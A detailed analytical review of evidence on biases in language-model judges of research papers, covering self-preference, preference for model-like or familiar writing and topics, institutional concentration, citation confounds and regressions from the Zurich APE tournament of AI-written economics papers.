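Perplexity also explains only part of judges' preference for answers in English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed judges a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Most judges leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English, despite instructions to ignore language. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging in many languages, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about -0.3 to -0.4. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in its preferences that perplexity accounted for, roughly 9% to 16%.

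Adding the answer's language improved predictions of this judge's preferences, most for Yoruba and only slightly for Chinese. But English is more familiar to these models than Yoruba is, so the result may mean that perplexity captures familiarity poorly. Perplexity is also a noisy measure, because an answer can have high perplexity merely because the model would have phrased it differently, and Zhou and colleagues corrected for this imperfectly. This noise makes perplexity look less important than it is.

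Familiar wording therefore explains some self-preference, but probably not all of it. The rewriting experiment gives the most direct estimate, 30% to 60%, but it covers only two small models and measures the effect of style as a whole. The share probably varies with the model and the task. In Chen and colleagues' chat test, self-preference fell from 42 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2 points in the 14-billion-parameter version, but GPT-5, a far stronger model, had the highest ratio in the coding test.

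### Papers by models and papers by people

A preference for machine-written text would matter more in research if it extended to whole papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 human-written submissions to ICLR, ten on each of ten machine learning topics, and had DeepSeek models write a competing paper from the keywords of each. Running the experiments would have been too expensive, so the models predicted the results. To keep the machine-written papers from winning because they reported very large improvements, they capped each predicted improvement at the one reported in the matching human paper.

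Three models then reviewed the papers and scored them from 1 to 10. For each paper, three simulated reviewers gave scores, a simulated author replied, the reviewers scored the paper again, and a simulated chair gave a seventh score. The table shows the average scores from the study's updated version, which uses models from 2026.

| Reviewing model | Human-written papers | Model-written papers | Difference |
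|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 |

All three reviewers gave higher average scores to the machine-written papers, whose experiments had never been run, than to the human papers. ICLR had accepted 41 of the human papers, so they were not a weak sample. A preference for text from the reviewer's own model family doesn't explain the result either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from the same family as the models that wrote the papers, but GPT-5.5, from a different company, gave those papers about twice as large an advantage as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Either the reviewers favor machine-written papers in general, or these papers were better in some way that a reader could see.

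Li and colleagues selected the 15 pairs in which the reviewing model had favoured the machine-written paper by the widest margin, about 0.8 points on average. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written the papers. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

Those percentages come from 30 judgements: 17 for the human paper, 10 for the model's and 3 ties. Even if the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 about one time in four. So the check doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers, but it suggests that they saw no clear advantage in the machine-written papers that the model had rated much higher.

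The choice of pairs also limits the check. A judge's random errors are likely to be largest in the pairs with the widest gaps, so even an unbiased judge would probably disagree with people on some of them. The check provides little evidence about the other 85 pairs. Three of the 13 annotators were also co-authors of the study, and the annotators saw the papers without figures, references or appendices. Li and colleagues note that these cuts may have hurt the human papers more, which would make the preference for them more impressive.

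A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, including the reported results. Rewriting 40% of a paper raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. The research was the same, so the increase must have come from the presentation. Some of it may have been deserved, because a rewrite can make a paper clearer. Li and colleagues did not check this by having people score the rewritten versions.

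They did not measure perplexity, and their other measures of style are mixed evidence of predictability. The machine-written papers had shorter sentences than the human ones, averaging 9.3 words against 11.8, but longer words and a more varied vocabulary. A varied vocabulary could make a text harder to predict. The results are therefore better evidence that the reviewers favoured model-like writing than that they favoured predictable writing.

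The models' scores also depended on a paper's topic. Li and colleagues compared papers on the failures or risks of AI models with papers proposing new methods, pairing papers that ICLR's human reviewers had given the same score. The three models scored the papers on failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower, a penalty at least as large as most of the advantages in the table.

### Predictable is not the same as clear

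Clarity is a merit in research because readers can check a clear argument more easily and are less likely to misunderstand it. Clear writing is often predictable too, so a judge that rewards clarity can appear biased towards predictable text. But a sentence can have either quality without the other, as these invented examples show.

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Regular exercise lowers blood pressure. | The drug worked only in left-handed patients. |
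| Unclear | These findings have important implications across a range of contexts. | The null inverted along the dose-wise margin. |

The two clear sentences would get equal scores on clarity alone, but a judge biased towards predictable text would mark down the one about left-handed patients, which might report the most interesting finding of the four.

Some evidence suggests that judges do not simply reward clear writing. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared expert scores for journal articles with the scores ChatGPT gave based on titles and abstracts. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, the average sentence length of the abstract had a correlation of 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with the expert scores. The correlation was also higher for ChatGPT in the other five health and life science fields they examined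 this way.

The expert in this sample was Thelwall, and noise in one person's scores would weaken their correlation with any other measure. But noise would have to make up three quarters of the variance in his scores to halve a correlation. A larger set of 9,602 clinical medicine articles, with each department's average mark in the UK assessment as a proxy for the quality of its articles, gave a similar contrast of 0.27 to 0.04. Part of that gap is artificial, because a departmental average is an imprecise measure of any one article's quality.

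Not every judge seems to favour long sentences. In *LLM-REVal*, papers with longer sentences scored slightly lower, though that comparison mixes human and machine-written papers. Papers with longer words scored higher in both studies, which could reflect a preference for impressive language or just the vocabulary of more technical work. A judge could favour both predictable wording and difficult prose, because a long sentence made of stock academic phrases can be hard for a person to read but easy for a language model to predict.

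## Which topics judges favour among published articles

A paper can describe an obscure subject in ordinary language. The sentence "Here we show that losing this gene slows growth in hornworts" is phrased as conventionally as it would be for mice, but far fewer papers have been published on hornworts, a group of small plants. A judge that marked the paper down for that reason would be biased towards familiar topics, and rewording the paper wouldn't help. Perplexity is a poor measure of this bias because rare subjects come with rare words, so it reflects both topic and wording. Researchers have instead had judges assess thousands of papers and checked which subjects were rated highest.

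### Marks for 73,489 life-science articles

Thelwall randomly sampled up to 5,000 articles from each of MDPI's 15 largest life-science journals. All came from 2020 to 2023, which limits the amount of AI-written text in the sample. Two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's older and smaller Gemma 3 27B, were instructed to mark the articles on the UK assessment's four-point scale, using its definition of quality as rigour, originality and significance. Each model marked every article five times from its title and abstract and five times from its full text, and Thelwall averaged each set of five. The models gave almost 1.5 million overall marks in total.

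To see which subjects received higher marks, Thelwall split the articles at the median mark and compared how often each word appeared in the titles and abstracts of the two halves. A chi-squared test shows whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. But if 10,000 words had no connection with the marks, about 500 would still pass the usual 5% threshold. Thelwall therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold to limit the share of false positives among the words it flags.

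These are some of the results for GPT-OSS when it saw only titles and abstracts:

| Word | Share of higher-scoring articles | Share of lower-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| here | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Research on viruses, genes and cells tended to get high marks, and research on patients, students and survey answers tended to get low ones. The word "we" had the strongest statistical association with marks, but it does not indicate an article's subject. The differences in marks were modest. Articles in *Viruses*, the highest-scoring journal, averaged 2.69, compared with 2.21 in *Medicina*, the lowest.

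The favoured topics are not clearly the familiar ones. When Thelwall sorted the articles into 25 groups with similar vocabulary, virus research scored highest, but articles about Covid-19 and health scored lowest. Few subjects attracted more papers than Covid-19 in those years, so a judge that rewarded popular topics should have scored those papers highly. Perhaps many of them were hurried and deserved low scores. The terms with the highest average scores were "cryo-EM", a technique for imaging molecules in near-atomic detail, and "capsids", the protein shells of viruses. These terms suggest that the judge favours molecular detail more than popularity.

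Some journals may also be more selective than others. If *Viruses* accepts only strong papers, articles about viruses should score well. To control for this, Thelwall repeated the word tests within each journal. The word "we" was associated with higher scores in 11 of the 15 journals, and "genes" and "mice" were in four. "Patients" was associated with lower scores in six journals and "students" in three.

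The other topic words were less consistent. "Viruses" was associated with higher marks in only two journals, while "cells" was associated with higher marks in two and lower marks in two others. Words typical of interview research, such as "qualitative" and "themes", were associated with higher marks in one journal each, although UK assessors had tended to give such research lower marks. Some unevenness is expected, because "we" can appear in an article on any subject but few articles in a food journal concern mice. Still, the preference for a style of writing is better established across journals than the preference for any one topic.

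### What disagreement between judges can prove

Virus research may be better than other research, so high marks for it don't show bias. Human experts also have similar preferences. In the UK assessment, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues found that words such as "genes", "cells" and "mice" went with higher marks in some fields, as did "we" and "here we show that". They attributed the effect of "we" to the house style of prestigious journals. The word appeared in 99% of abstracts in *Nature*, compared with 61% of the assessed articles. House style can't directly explain a difference within a single journal, but a model could have learned to associate "we" with leading journals and applied that association when judging articles from the same journal.

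An article's quality is the same whichever judge marks it, so Thelwall's main argument doesn't need to establish how good virus research is. One judge may be stricter than another, but if neither favours particular topics, the gap between their average marks should be about the same for every topic. When the judges marked from titles and abstracts, the gap varied. Gemma 3 was more generous than GPT-OSS by 0.23 points overall, but by only 0.15 in *Viruses* and by 0.29 in *Diagnostics*. Word tests on the gap showed that GPT-OSS gave relatively higher marks to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma 3 to machine learning and randomised trials. At least one judge's errors must therefore vary by topic, which makes that judge biased.

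One possible objection is that the judges merely spread their marks differently. GPT-OSS's journal averages spanned 0.48 points and Gemma 3's only 0.38. A judge that bunches its marks will underrate the best topics and overrate the worst even if it puts every article in the right order, so the bunching would do no harm if the marks were used only for ranking.

Bunching can't explain everything, because the two models also seem to order topics slightly differently. If they ranked the articles in the same order, their top halves would contain the same articles, and each word would be equally common in both. But the difference between the halves was larger for GPT-OSS with "virus" (8.7% and 3.2%, compared with Gemma 3's 8.0% and 3.6%) and larger for Gemma 3 with "mice" (6.4% and 2.2%, compared with GPT-OSS's 6.2% and 2.8%). Random error in one judge would tend to shrink that judge's difference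 for both words.

The same reasoning applies when a single judge marks an article twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text. Gemma 3 gave relatively higher marks to studies of patients when it had only the abstract, and to studies of soil when it had the full text. GPT-OSS gave relatively higher marks to studies of machine learning when it had only the abstract, and to studies of food quality when it had the full text. Each judge is therefore biased on at least one kind of input.

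If a judge's average mark for a topic changes when it reads abstracts instead of full articles, it has misjudged the topic on one input or the other. An abstract contains less information, so the marks for individual articles should differ. But a judge with accurate expectations about patient studies would give them the right average mark even from abstracts, because the articles that turned out better than their abstracts suggested would balance those that turned out worse.

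The argument can't establish which judge is wrong, or by how much, because it uses only the difference between their scores, and any preference they share cancels out. If GPT-OSS added 0.5 points to every virus paper and Gemma 3 added 0.3, the difference would be 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if GPT-OSS added 0.2 and Gemma 3 were unbiased, or if GPT-OSS were unbiased and Gemma 3 took off 0.2.

The part the two models share could easily be larger than the part that differs. The words "we" and "here" were the two strongest predictors of a high mark from both models, and their average marks for the 15 journals correlated at 0.93 or higher. Thelwall also notes evidence that large models differ less from one another than small ones do. If so, this test will detect less as models grow, whether or not they become fairer.

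The argument also does not show that familiarity is the cause. Thelwall suggests that one model's training text may have covered some topics more fully than the other's, which would be a familiarity bias. But the models might give different weights to rigour and originality, or might be unable to follow complex methods and assume that they are sound. Testing the familiarity explanation would require counts of how often each topic appeared in the training text, which the study did not have.

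Comparing a judge's marks with human marks could help show which way it errs. Thelwall describes earlier work on clinical medicine in which ChatGPT-4o mini rated genetics and other theoretical biology higher, relative to studies of patients, than expert assessments implied. Biologists tend to announce discoveries, while clinical researchers may write more cautiously and aim for reliable benefits to patients. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) also suggests that ChatGPT may undervalue applied clinical research.

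However, the expert marks in this work were averages for whole university departments. If a department's genetics papers really were better than its patient studies, both would still have the same expert mark, and a model that correctly scored the genetics papers higher would look biased. The comparison therefore suggests a bias against patient studies but does not establish one.

### A ranking that favoured applied work

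Zhang and colleagues compared a judge's choices with human decisions on the same papers. They had GPT-4o mini act as a senior conference official who could accept only one of two submissions. It received the title, abstract, captions and main text of each and had to weigh novelty, significance, clarity, methodology and practical implications. The judge made three million such choices for ICLR 2024, which put each paper in roughly 840 comparisons and cost about $1,350. They then fitted a ranking to these choices and accepted as many papers as the human reviewers had.

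The model identified highly cited papers far better when it compared papers in pairs than when it rated them individually, but the pairwise method took about a hundred times as many calls to the model. With only 1,000 comparisons, too few for most papers to appear even once, the ranking was little better than chance.

The judge and the human reviewers accepted rather different papers. Of those that the humans accepted, the judge accepted 41%, when random selection would have matched 31%. Some of the disagreement followed the subject of the paper:

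| Research area at ICLR 2024 | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 32% | 56% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Optimisation | 31% | 12% |
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |

The same preference for applied work appeared in the previous year's papers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it arose because the model's training text contained a great deal of practical material, or because the model was weak at advanced mathematics. The second explanation doesn't involve familiarity, and it may matter less for newer models, which are much better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini.

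These preferences are almost the opposite of those in the life sciences, where the judges favoured molecular and theoretical research over studies of patients. The results don't contradict each other, because both the models and the fields differ. But they make it unlikely that judges in general favour either theory or practice, and an organiser couldn't safely apply a correction developed in one field to another.

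Newer models also differ from human reviewers more in some research areas than in others. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared ratings by 12 models with human ratings of the same conference papers. At ICLR 2025, the models' ratings tended to exceed human ratings most for papers on machine learning systems, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. The gaps were often smaller, or varied more between models, for neuroscience, reinforcement learning, and AI safety and fairness. Llama-3.3-70B and the Gemini and Qwen models gave higher ratings than humans in most areas, while GPT-5.4 gave higher ratings in some areas and lower ratings in others. The sample had about 300 papers from that conference, or around 15 per area, so the figure for any one area is rough.

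Li, Xiong and colleagues also sorted the reviewers' criticisms by type and found that nearly all the models criticised papers for lack of clarity less often than humans did, while several criticised them more often for being hard to reproduce. Such differences could indirectly lead a model to favour some topics. A judge that weights reproducibility heavily will favour fields where researchers normally publish their code or describe every step, even if the topic itself has no effect on its marks.

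### Less novel topics

Zhang and colleagues also measured how unusual each paper's topic was. They used an OpenAI model to turn every abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then took the distance from each abstract to its nearest neighbour at the same conference. A short distance means that at least one other paper was about something very similar. (Literature support, which measures how densely existing papers surround a given one, rests on the same idea.)

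At every conference examined, the papers the judge ranked highest had closer neighbours on average than the papers in the human reviewers' top tiers. This is more direct evidence of a preference for familiar topics than the word lists are, because it measures crowding and uses human decisions as a baseline. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) describes a related experiment by Machado. Human reviewers of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund were more likely to back those they rated as novel, but ChatGPT-4o, which compared the proposals in pairs, was not.

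The distance measure has weaknesses. An original solution to a popular problem will have close neighbours, because its abstract describes the same problem as many others. The embedding may also respond to wording, so stock phrases could make an abstract's topic seem more common than it is. And the papers from one year of a conference are a small part of a model's training data.

The judge also accepted far fewer theory papers than the human reviewers did. If theory papers tend to lie further from their neighbours, accepting fewer of them would lower the average distance even if the judge did not favour crowded topics. Zhang and colleagues built a version of their ranking that accepted the same share of each area as the human reviewers, but they measured novelty in the version without this control. Measuring it in both versions would show how much of the fall in novelty comes from the mix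 of areas.

### Concentration in a few institutions

The judge's top-tier papers were also more concentrated in a few institutions than the human reviewers' were. Ten institutions accounted for 43.8% of the judge's top-tier papers at ICLR 2023, compared with 27.0% for the human reviewers, and for 37.2% compared with 26.7% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also found a higher Gini coefficient for the judge's papers at every conference. The coefficient is 0 when every institution has an equal share and approaches 1 when one institution has nearly everything.

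This is surprising, because the prompt had no place for authors' names or affiliations. The model may have recognised some of the papers. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), Howell, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could name who wrote six out of ten recent journal articles, apparently because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training text. They had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, after both ICLR conferences, so its training text could also have included some of those papers.

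Recognition could affect an article's score because the model gives slightly higher scores to work from well-known institutions. Howell and colleagues gave it identical articles under different affiliations. Articles attributed to two little-known state universities scored about 1% lower than those attributed to Harvard or Stanford when the model acted as an editor, and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 252 ICLR 2025 papers, in which all nine models favoured highly ranked institutions. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini rated the version attributed to the stronger institution higher in 15.3% of comparisons and lower in 6.2%, with ties in the rest.

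Those effects are small even when the judge can see the affiliation, so recognition alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 27% to 44%, although small differences matter more at the very top of a ranking. The text can also reveal where a study comes from. In Thelwall's sample, GPT-OSS tended to give low marks to abstracts that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia.

A more benign explanation is that large institutions can afford bigger experiments and more help with writing, and the judge ranks the resulting papers higher. If those papers really are better, the effect comes from how they were produced, not from how they were judged. But the human reviewers read the same papers and chose a less concentrated group, so either they undervalued this work or the judge overvalued it. The choice of areas could also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues again used the version of the ranking without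 the control.

### Whether citations reward the same papers

The strongest evidence for the ranking is that the articles chosen with it received as many citations as those chosen by human reviewers. But citation counts may also favour familiar topics. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) calls this research volume bias. An article on a topic few people study tends to receive fewer citations than one on a popular topic, because fewer later papers have a reason to cite it.

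Suppose that papers on a crowded topic average 15 citations and equally good papers on a quiet topic average 5. Papers picked at random from an equal mix of the two would average 10. A judge that always picked papers on the crowded topic would average 15, so its bias would be mistaken for skill even though it had not assessed quality.

Zhang and colleagues' version with the control for areas partly tests whether the ranking gained citations by favouring highly cited areas. The papers it chose averaged 18.97 citations, about one fewer than those chosen without the control and slightly fewer than the human reviewers' choices. A preference for highly cited areas therefore explains only about one of the 11.4 citations that the ranking gained over random selection. But the control used only the conference's 20 broad areas, each of which contains both crowded and neglected questions. A judge could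 match the human reviewers' mix of areas exactly and still choose the most fashionable papers within each area.

The timing of citation counts may add to the problem. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied more than a million articles from 2001 and counted an article as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in new ways. Novel articles often took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years. Zhang and colleagues published their results less than two years after the ICLR 2024 submissions became public, so their citation counts could miss such late recognition.

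*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) concludes that early and later citations correlate strongly and that long-delayed recognition is rare, which suggests that citation counts over short periods are usually good enough. The overall correlation can be strong even if early citations predict later ones poorly for unusual papers, because those papers are a small minority and have little effect on it. A study of bias against unusual work, however, needs counts that are reliable for that minority.

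Comparing citations puts the judge at a disadvantage because papers that human reviewers accept are presented at the conference, and the publicity brings them citations. Many of the judge's choices had been rejected and lacked this publicity, but its selection was still cited about as much as the reviewers' selection. This counts in the judge's favour. It could mean that the judge selected good papers the reviewers had missed, or that papers on popular topics attract citations even without being presented at a conference.

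A language model's scores may agree with citation counts but not with expert opinion, as medicine shows. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) found that ChatGPT's scores rose with citation counts in every field examined, including medicine. But in earlier research on the UK's clinical medicine category, ChatGPT tended to give lower scores to articles from departments that experts had marked more highly. The conflict may be weaker than it looks, because the two samples covered different articles and only a few departments may have driven the UK result. Still, checking ChatGPT against citations alone would have given no sign that it might disagree with experts.

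## A tournament of AI-written economics papers

A judge may rate papers on popular topics highly because it prefers those topics or because researchers do better work on them. An economics tournament in Zurich can help distinguish these explanations, because one judge ranks papers by AI agents alongside papers by human economists. If the judge prefers popular topics, that preference should affect its rankings of both groups.

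### How the tournament works

The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs the Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes how David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it in early 2026 because most of the world's policies are never rigorously evaluated. A user chooses settings such as the policy area, the method and how adventurous the question should be. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then finds a question, downloads public data, analyses it and writes the paper.

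Li found that 74% of the AI papers used a method called difference-in-differences, compared with only 24% of the human ones. To study a rise in the minimum wage with this method, an economist might compare the change in employment in states that raised it with the change over the same period in states that did not.

Other models review each paper before it enters the tournament. *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's methodology page, lists six stages of review, plus checks for invented data and tests of whether results can be reproduced. Papers that fail these integrity checks receive "virtual losses", which count against them in the tournament.

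The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The lab chose a judge from a different company than the model that writes the papers, to avoid self-preference. The judge compares two papers at a time, in both orders, with no indication of who wrote them, and TrueSkill turns the verdicts into a ranking. The human papers come from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

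According to Zampa, the judge is instructed to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom, credible identification of causal effects (even when the study finds none), and openness about limitations. It is also instructed to penalise weak identification, violated assumptions, shallow analysis without robustness checks, and failed placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist.

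A judge that followed these instructions would prefer a novel question to a familiar one if the papers were otherwise equal. In practice, the tournament judge's rankings seem to depend more on execution than on ideas. Li found that a paper's rank had a correlation of 0.40 with its execution score and 0.22 with its score for idea quality. But Li used the tournament's judging model to score execution and other models to score ideas, which may account for part of the difference.

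In February the project had 264 papers, and AI papers were winning 3.5% of their matches against human ones. By April it had about 1,000 papers, and Li reported that human papers won 82.9% of these matches, which leaves about 17% for the AI papers. The lab had also switched judges by then, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the higher win rate doesn't show that the AI papers improved.

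*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a November article in *The Economist* about the latest assessment of the papers. Together with Olaf Willner, a colleague, Yanagizawa-Drott ran 1,000 of the project's papers through an AI verifier. It found mistakes in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. The verification company Refine separately checked 100 papers accepted by top economics journals and found that about one in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But when the judge compares two AI papers, it is usually choosing between two seriously flawed ones. The project warns against using its papers to make policy, according to a catalogue entry also titled *Project APE* (2026).

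### Measuring literature support

Zampa used the tournament to test whether AI agents do better on topics that many economists have already written about. The data, from 13 April 2026, covered 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The human papers scored far higher, with an average Elo rating of 1743 compared with 1263 for the AI papers.

To measure how crowded each paper's topic was, Zampa downloaded 1,674,731 English-language economics abstracts dating from 2000 onwards from OpenAlex, an open database of research. A language model turned every abstract into an embedding, and Zampa calculated each paper's literature support from its nearest neighbours:

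S = (1/k) × [exp((s1 - 1)/τ) + exp((s2 - 1)/τ) + ... + exp((sk - 1)/τ)]

Here s1 is the cosine similarity between the paper's abstract and its nearest neighbour, s2 is the similarity to the next nearest, and so on. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The exponential turns each similarity into a weight, which is 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards zero as the similarity falls. The formula averages these weights over the k nearest neighbours. Zampa set k at 100.

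The bandwidth, τ, controls how fast the weights shrink. The invented example below uses three neighbours and a bandwidth of 0.10.

| Topic of the paper | Similarities | Weights | Literature support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wages and jobs | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.368, 0.135, 0.050 | 0.184 |
| Ferry timetables and island schools | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.018, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.011 |

The minimum wage paper has about 17 times as much support as the ferry paper. With a bandwidth of 0.20, distant neighbours count for more, and the ratio falls to 4. Zampa repeated the analysis with six bandwidths from 0.05 to 0.20 to check that the results didn't depend on this choice.

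The last step puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting the average for all abstracts and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. If the average were 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.04, the minimum wage paper would score 2.1 and the ferry paper -2.2.

Zampa points out that an abstract omits much of what the judge reads, and that economics abstracts only roughly represent a model's training text. The collection of abstracts included the APE papers themselves, so an AI paper could score highly partly because it resembled other AI papers. OpenAlex may also contain the human papers or their earlier drafts, and Zampa does not mention removing them.

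A copy can affect a paper's support score because it gets a weight close to 1. If the paper's other neighbours all had a similarity of 0.7, one exact copy would raise its support by about a fifth at a bandwidth of 0.10 and roughly fivefold at 0.05. If some human papers have copies in the database and others don't, their support scores will be noisy, which would tend to hide any link between support and ratings.

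### What the regressions found

Zampa used regressions to estimate how a paper's rating changes with its literature support when certain other factors are held constant. The fullest version was:

rating = α + β·Z + ρ·(AI × Z) + γ·AI + δ·Q + λ·M + error

Z is the paper's literature support on the common scale, and AI is 1 for an AI paper and 0 for a human one. The slope, or the change in rating for each standard deviation of support, is therefore β for human papers and β + ρ for AI papers. The difference between the slopes, ρ, is the interaction. The γ term allows for the overall gap in ratings between the two groups. Q is the share of a paper's matches that were against AI papers, and M is its number of matches. The model includes both because ratings can depend on a paper's opponents and number of matches.

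Zampa also ran a version with one slope for all papers, and separate regressions for AI and human papers. All the regressions used at most 928 AI papers, because 53 had no recorded matches. The table gives the results at a bandwidth of 0.10, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column uses the cautious TrueSkill score that determines APE's ranking, which is the mean minus three times the uncertainty.

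| Estimate | Elo points | TrueSkill points |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for all papers together | 35.8 (0.2 to 71.3) | 0.78 (-0.22 to 1.78) |
| Slope for AI papers alone | 45.0 (6.9 to 83.1) | 1.20 (0.15 to 2.26) |
| Slope for human papers alone | 10.8 (-34.3 to 56.0) | 0.27 (-0.74 to 1.28) |
| Interaction (AI slope minus human slope) | 71.5 (-35.0 to 178.1) | 3.26 (0.27 to 6.25) |

AI papers with more literature support had higher ratings on both measures. This held at all six bandwidths, with Elo estimates from about 33 to 95 points, but the six results aren't independent because they use the same papers. An advantage of 45 points would raise a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to 56%. That advantage is small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human and AI papers, and the true advantage could be as low as 7 points.

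For human papers, the estimated slopes were close to zero, and none was statistically significant at any bandwidth.

### The case for a production-side effect

The same judge rated the AI and human papers. Zampa argues that if a familiarity bias in the judge were the whole explanation, human papers on well-supported topics should have gained as well, but they show no clear sign of this. Zampa concludes that the effect probably arises at least partly because AI agents write better papers when they have more earlier work to draw on, but calls this conclusion suggestive, mainly because the tournament includes so few human papers.

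The judge's instructions give the argument some support. The judge was told to reward novel questions, so it should, if anything, have marked familiar ones down, and the AI papers' advantage on familiar topics may understate how much better they are. But the TASTE test on AI safety proposals showed that models don't always follow such instructions.

The virtual losses could also lower the ratings of AI papers on obscure topics, regardless of the judge's preferences. An agent working on an obscure topic may find less usable data and be more likely to write code that fails the replication test. Published human papers would be unaffected. The lab could check for this effect by recalculating the ratings without the virtual losses.

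### Is the human slope really flatter?

The estimate for human papers is too uncertain to show that the judge treats them differently from AI papers. Its interval includes 45.0 Elo points, the estimate for AI papers, so the judge could be favouring familiar topics equally in both groups. Even if the true slope for human papers were 45 points, a sample this noisy would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. The TrueSkill scores are slightly more informative, but the AI estimate of 1.20 is still just inside the human interval, which ends at 1.28.

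*The Economist*, as quoted by Cowen, reported that humans performed equally well regardless of the size of the literature. The data fail to show a difference, but with only 41 papers, they don't establish that there is none.

The interaction term tests directly whether the two slopes differ. It is statistically significant with TrueSkill scores but not with Elo ratings, and the TrueSkill result is the best statistical evidence for Zampa's argument. However, the TrueSkill interaction is 3.26, while the slopes from the separate regressions, 1.20 and 0.27, differ by only 0.93. If the two separate estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for their difference is about -0.5 to 2.4. The same calculation for Elo gives a difference of 34 points, with an interval of about -25 to 93. Neither difference is statistically significant.

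The two methods disagree because the interaction regression assumes that a paper's opponents and number of matches affect its rating equally in both groups, whereas the separate regressions let these effects differ. The assumption is doubtful for the TrueSkill score, because an extra match can raise a new paper's score a lot by reducing its uncertainty but barely changes the score of a paper that has already been in hundreds. If the human papers have been in far more matches than the AI ones, a single value for λ will fit at least one group badly.

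AI papers make up 96% of the sample, so their slope in the regression with the interaction is probably close to the 1.20 found for AI papers alone. An interaction of 3.26 would then put the human slope at about -2, meaning that human papers on familiar topics do much worse than those on unfamiliar ones. The separate regression shows no sign of this.

### What a real difference would mean

Suppose that a larger study confirmed the slopes of 45 and 11 Elo points. Each slope would still be the sum of the judge's bias, b, and the real change in quality, c, as in the equation for familiar and unfamiliar proposals. The bias might be the same for both groups, but the change in quality could differ between AI agents and economists. Each row of this table would produce the same two slopes:

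| Explanation | Judge's bias | Change in quality, AI papers | Change in quality, human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-side only | 0 | 45 | 11 |
| Both | 11 | 34 | 0 |
| Judge-side for AI papers | 45 | 0 | -34 |

Zampa's conclusion fits the first two rows. The last row requires published human papers on familiar topics to be worse than those on unfamiliar ones, which could happen because of how journals select papers. If editors prefer familiar topics, a paper on an unfamiliar topic has to be unusually good to get published, so published papers on unfamiliar topics will be better on average. That could hide the judge's preference for familiar topics. If editors prefer novelty, published papers on familiar topics will tend to be better, which would strengthen Zampa's argument.

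The strict selection also leaves little variation in quality among the human papers, which averaged 4.85 for data and 4.88 for writing on Li's five-point scales. The Elo formula gives the average human paper a 94% chance of beating the average AI paper. An extra 45 points would raise this only to 95%, so it would take many such matches to detect a 45-point advantage.

Another possibility is that the judge's bias affects only weaker papers. The judge may choose a paper with clearly better data and a sounder design whatever its topic, but favor the more familiar topic when both papers are flawed in different ways. Such a bias would affect AI papers more than human ones, and could produce Zampa's results even if AI agents did equally good work on every topic.

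A fair test of this explanation would compare AI and human papers of similar quality, but few of the AI papers are good enough. Li found that only 7 of 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution, and 76 scored above the bottom quarter of human papers on both. Researchers could instead check whether the slope is flatter among the better AI papers. They would need to pick these papers without using the tournament ratings, which may already contain the bias, for example by taking the 158 papers in which the verifier found no severe error.

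The judge might also recognise some of the human papers. Zampa notes that even recent ones may have appeared in its training text as earlier drafts. If the judge gave every recognised paper the same bonus, the slope would not change. But it would flatten if recognition led the judge to rely more on a paper's reputation and less on its topic, or if the bonus went mostly to papers on unfamiliar topics.

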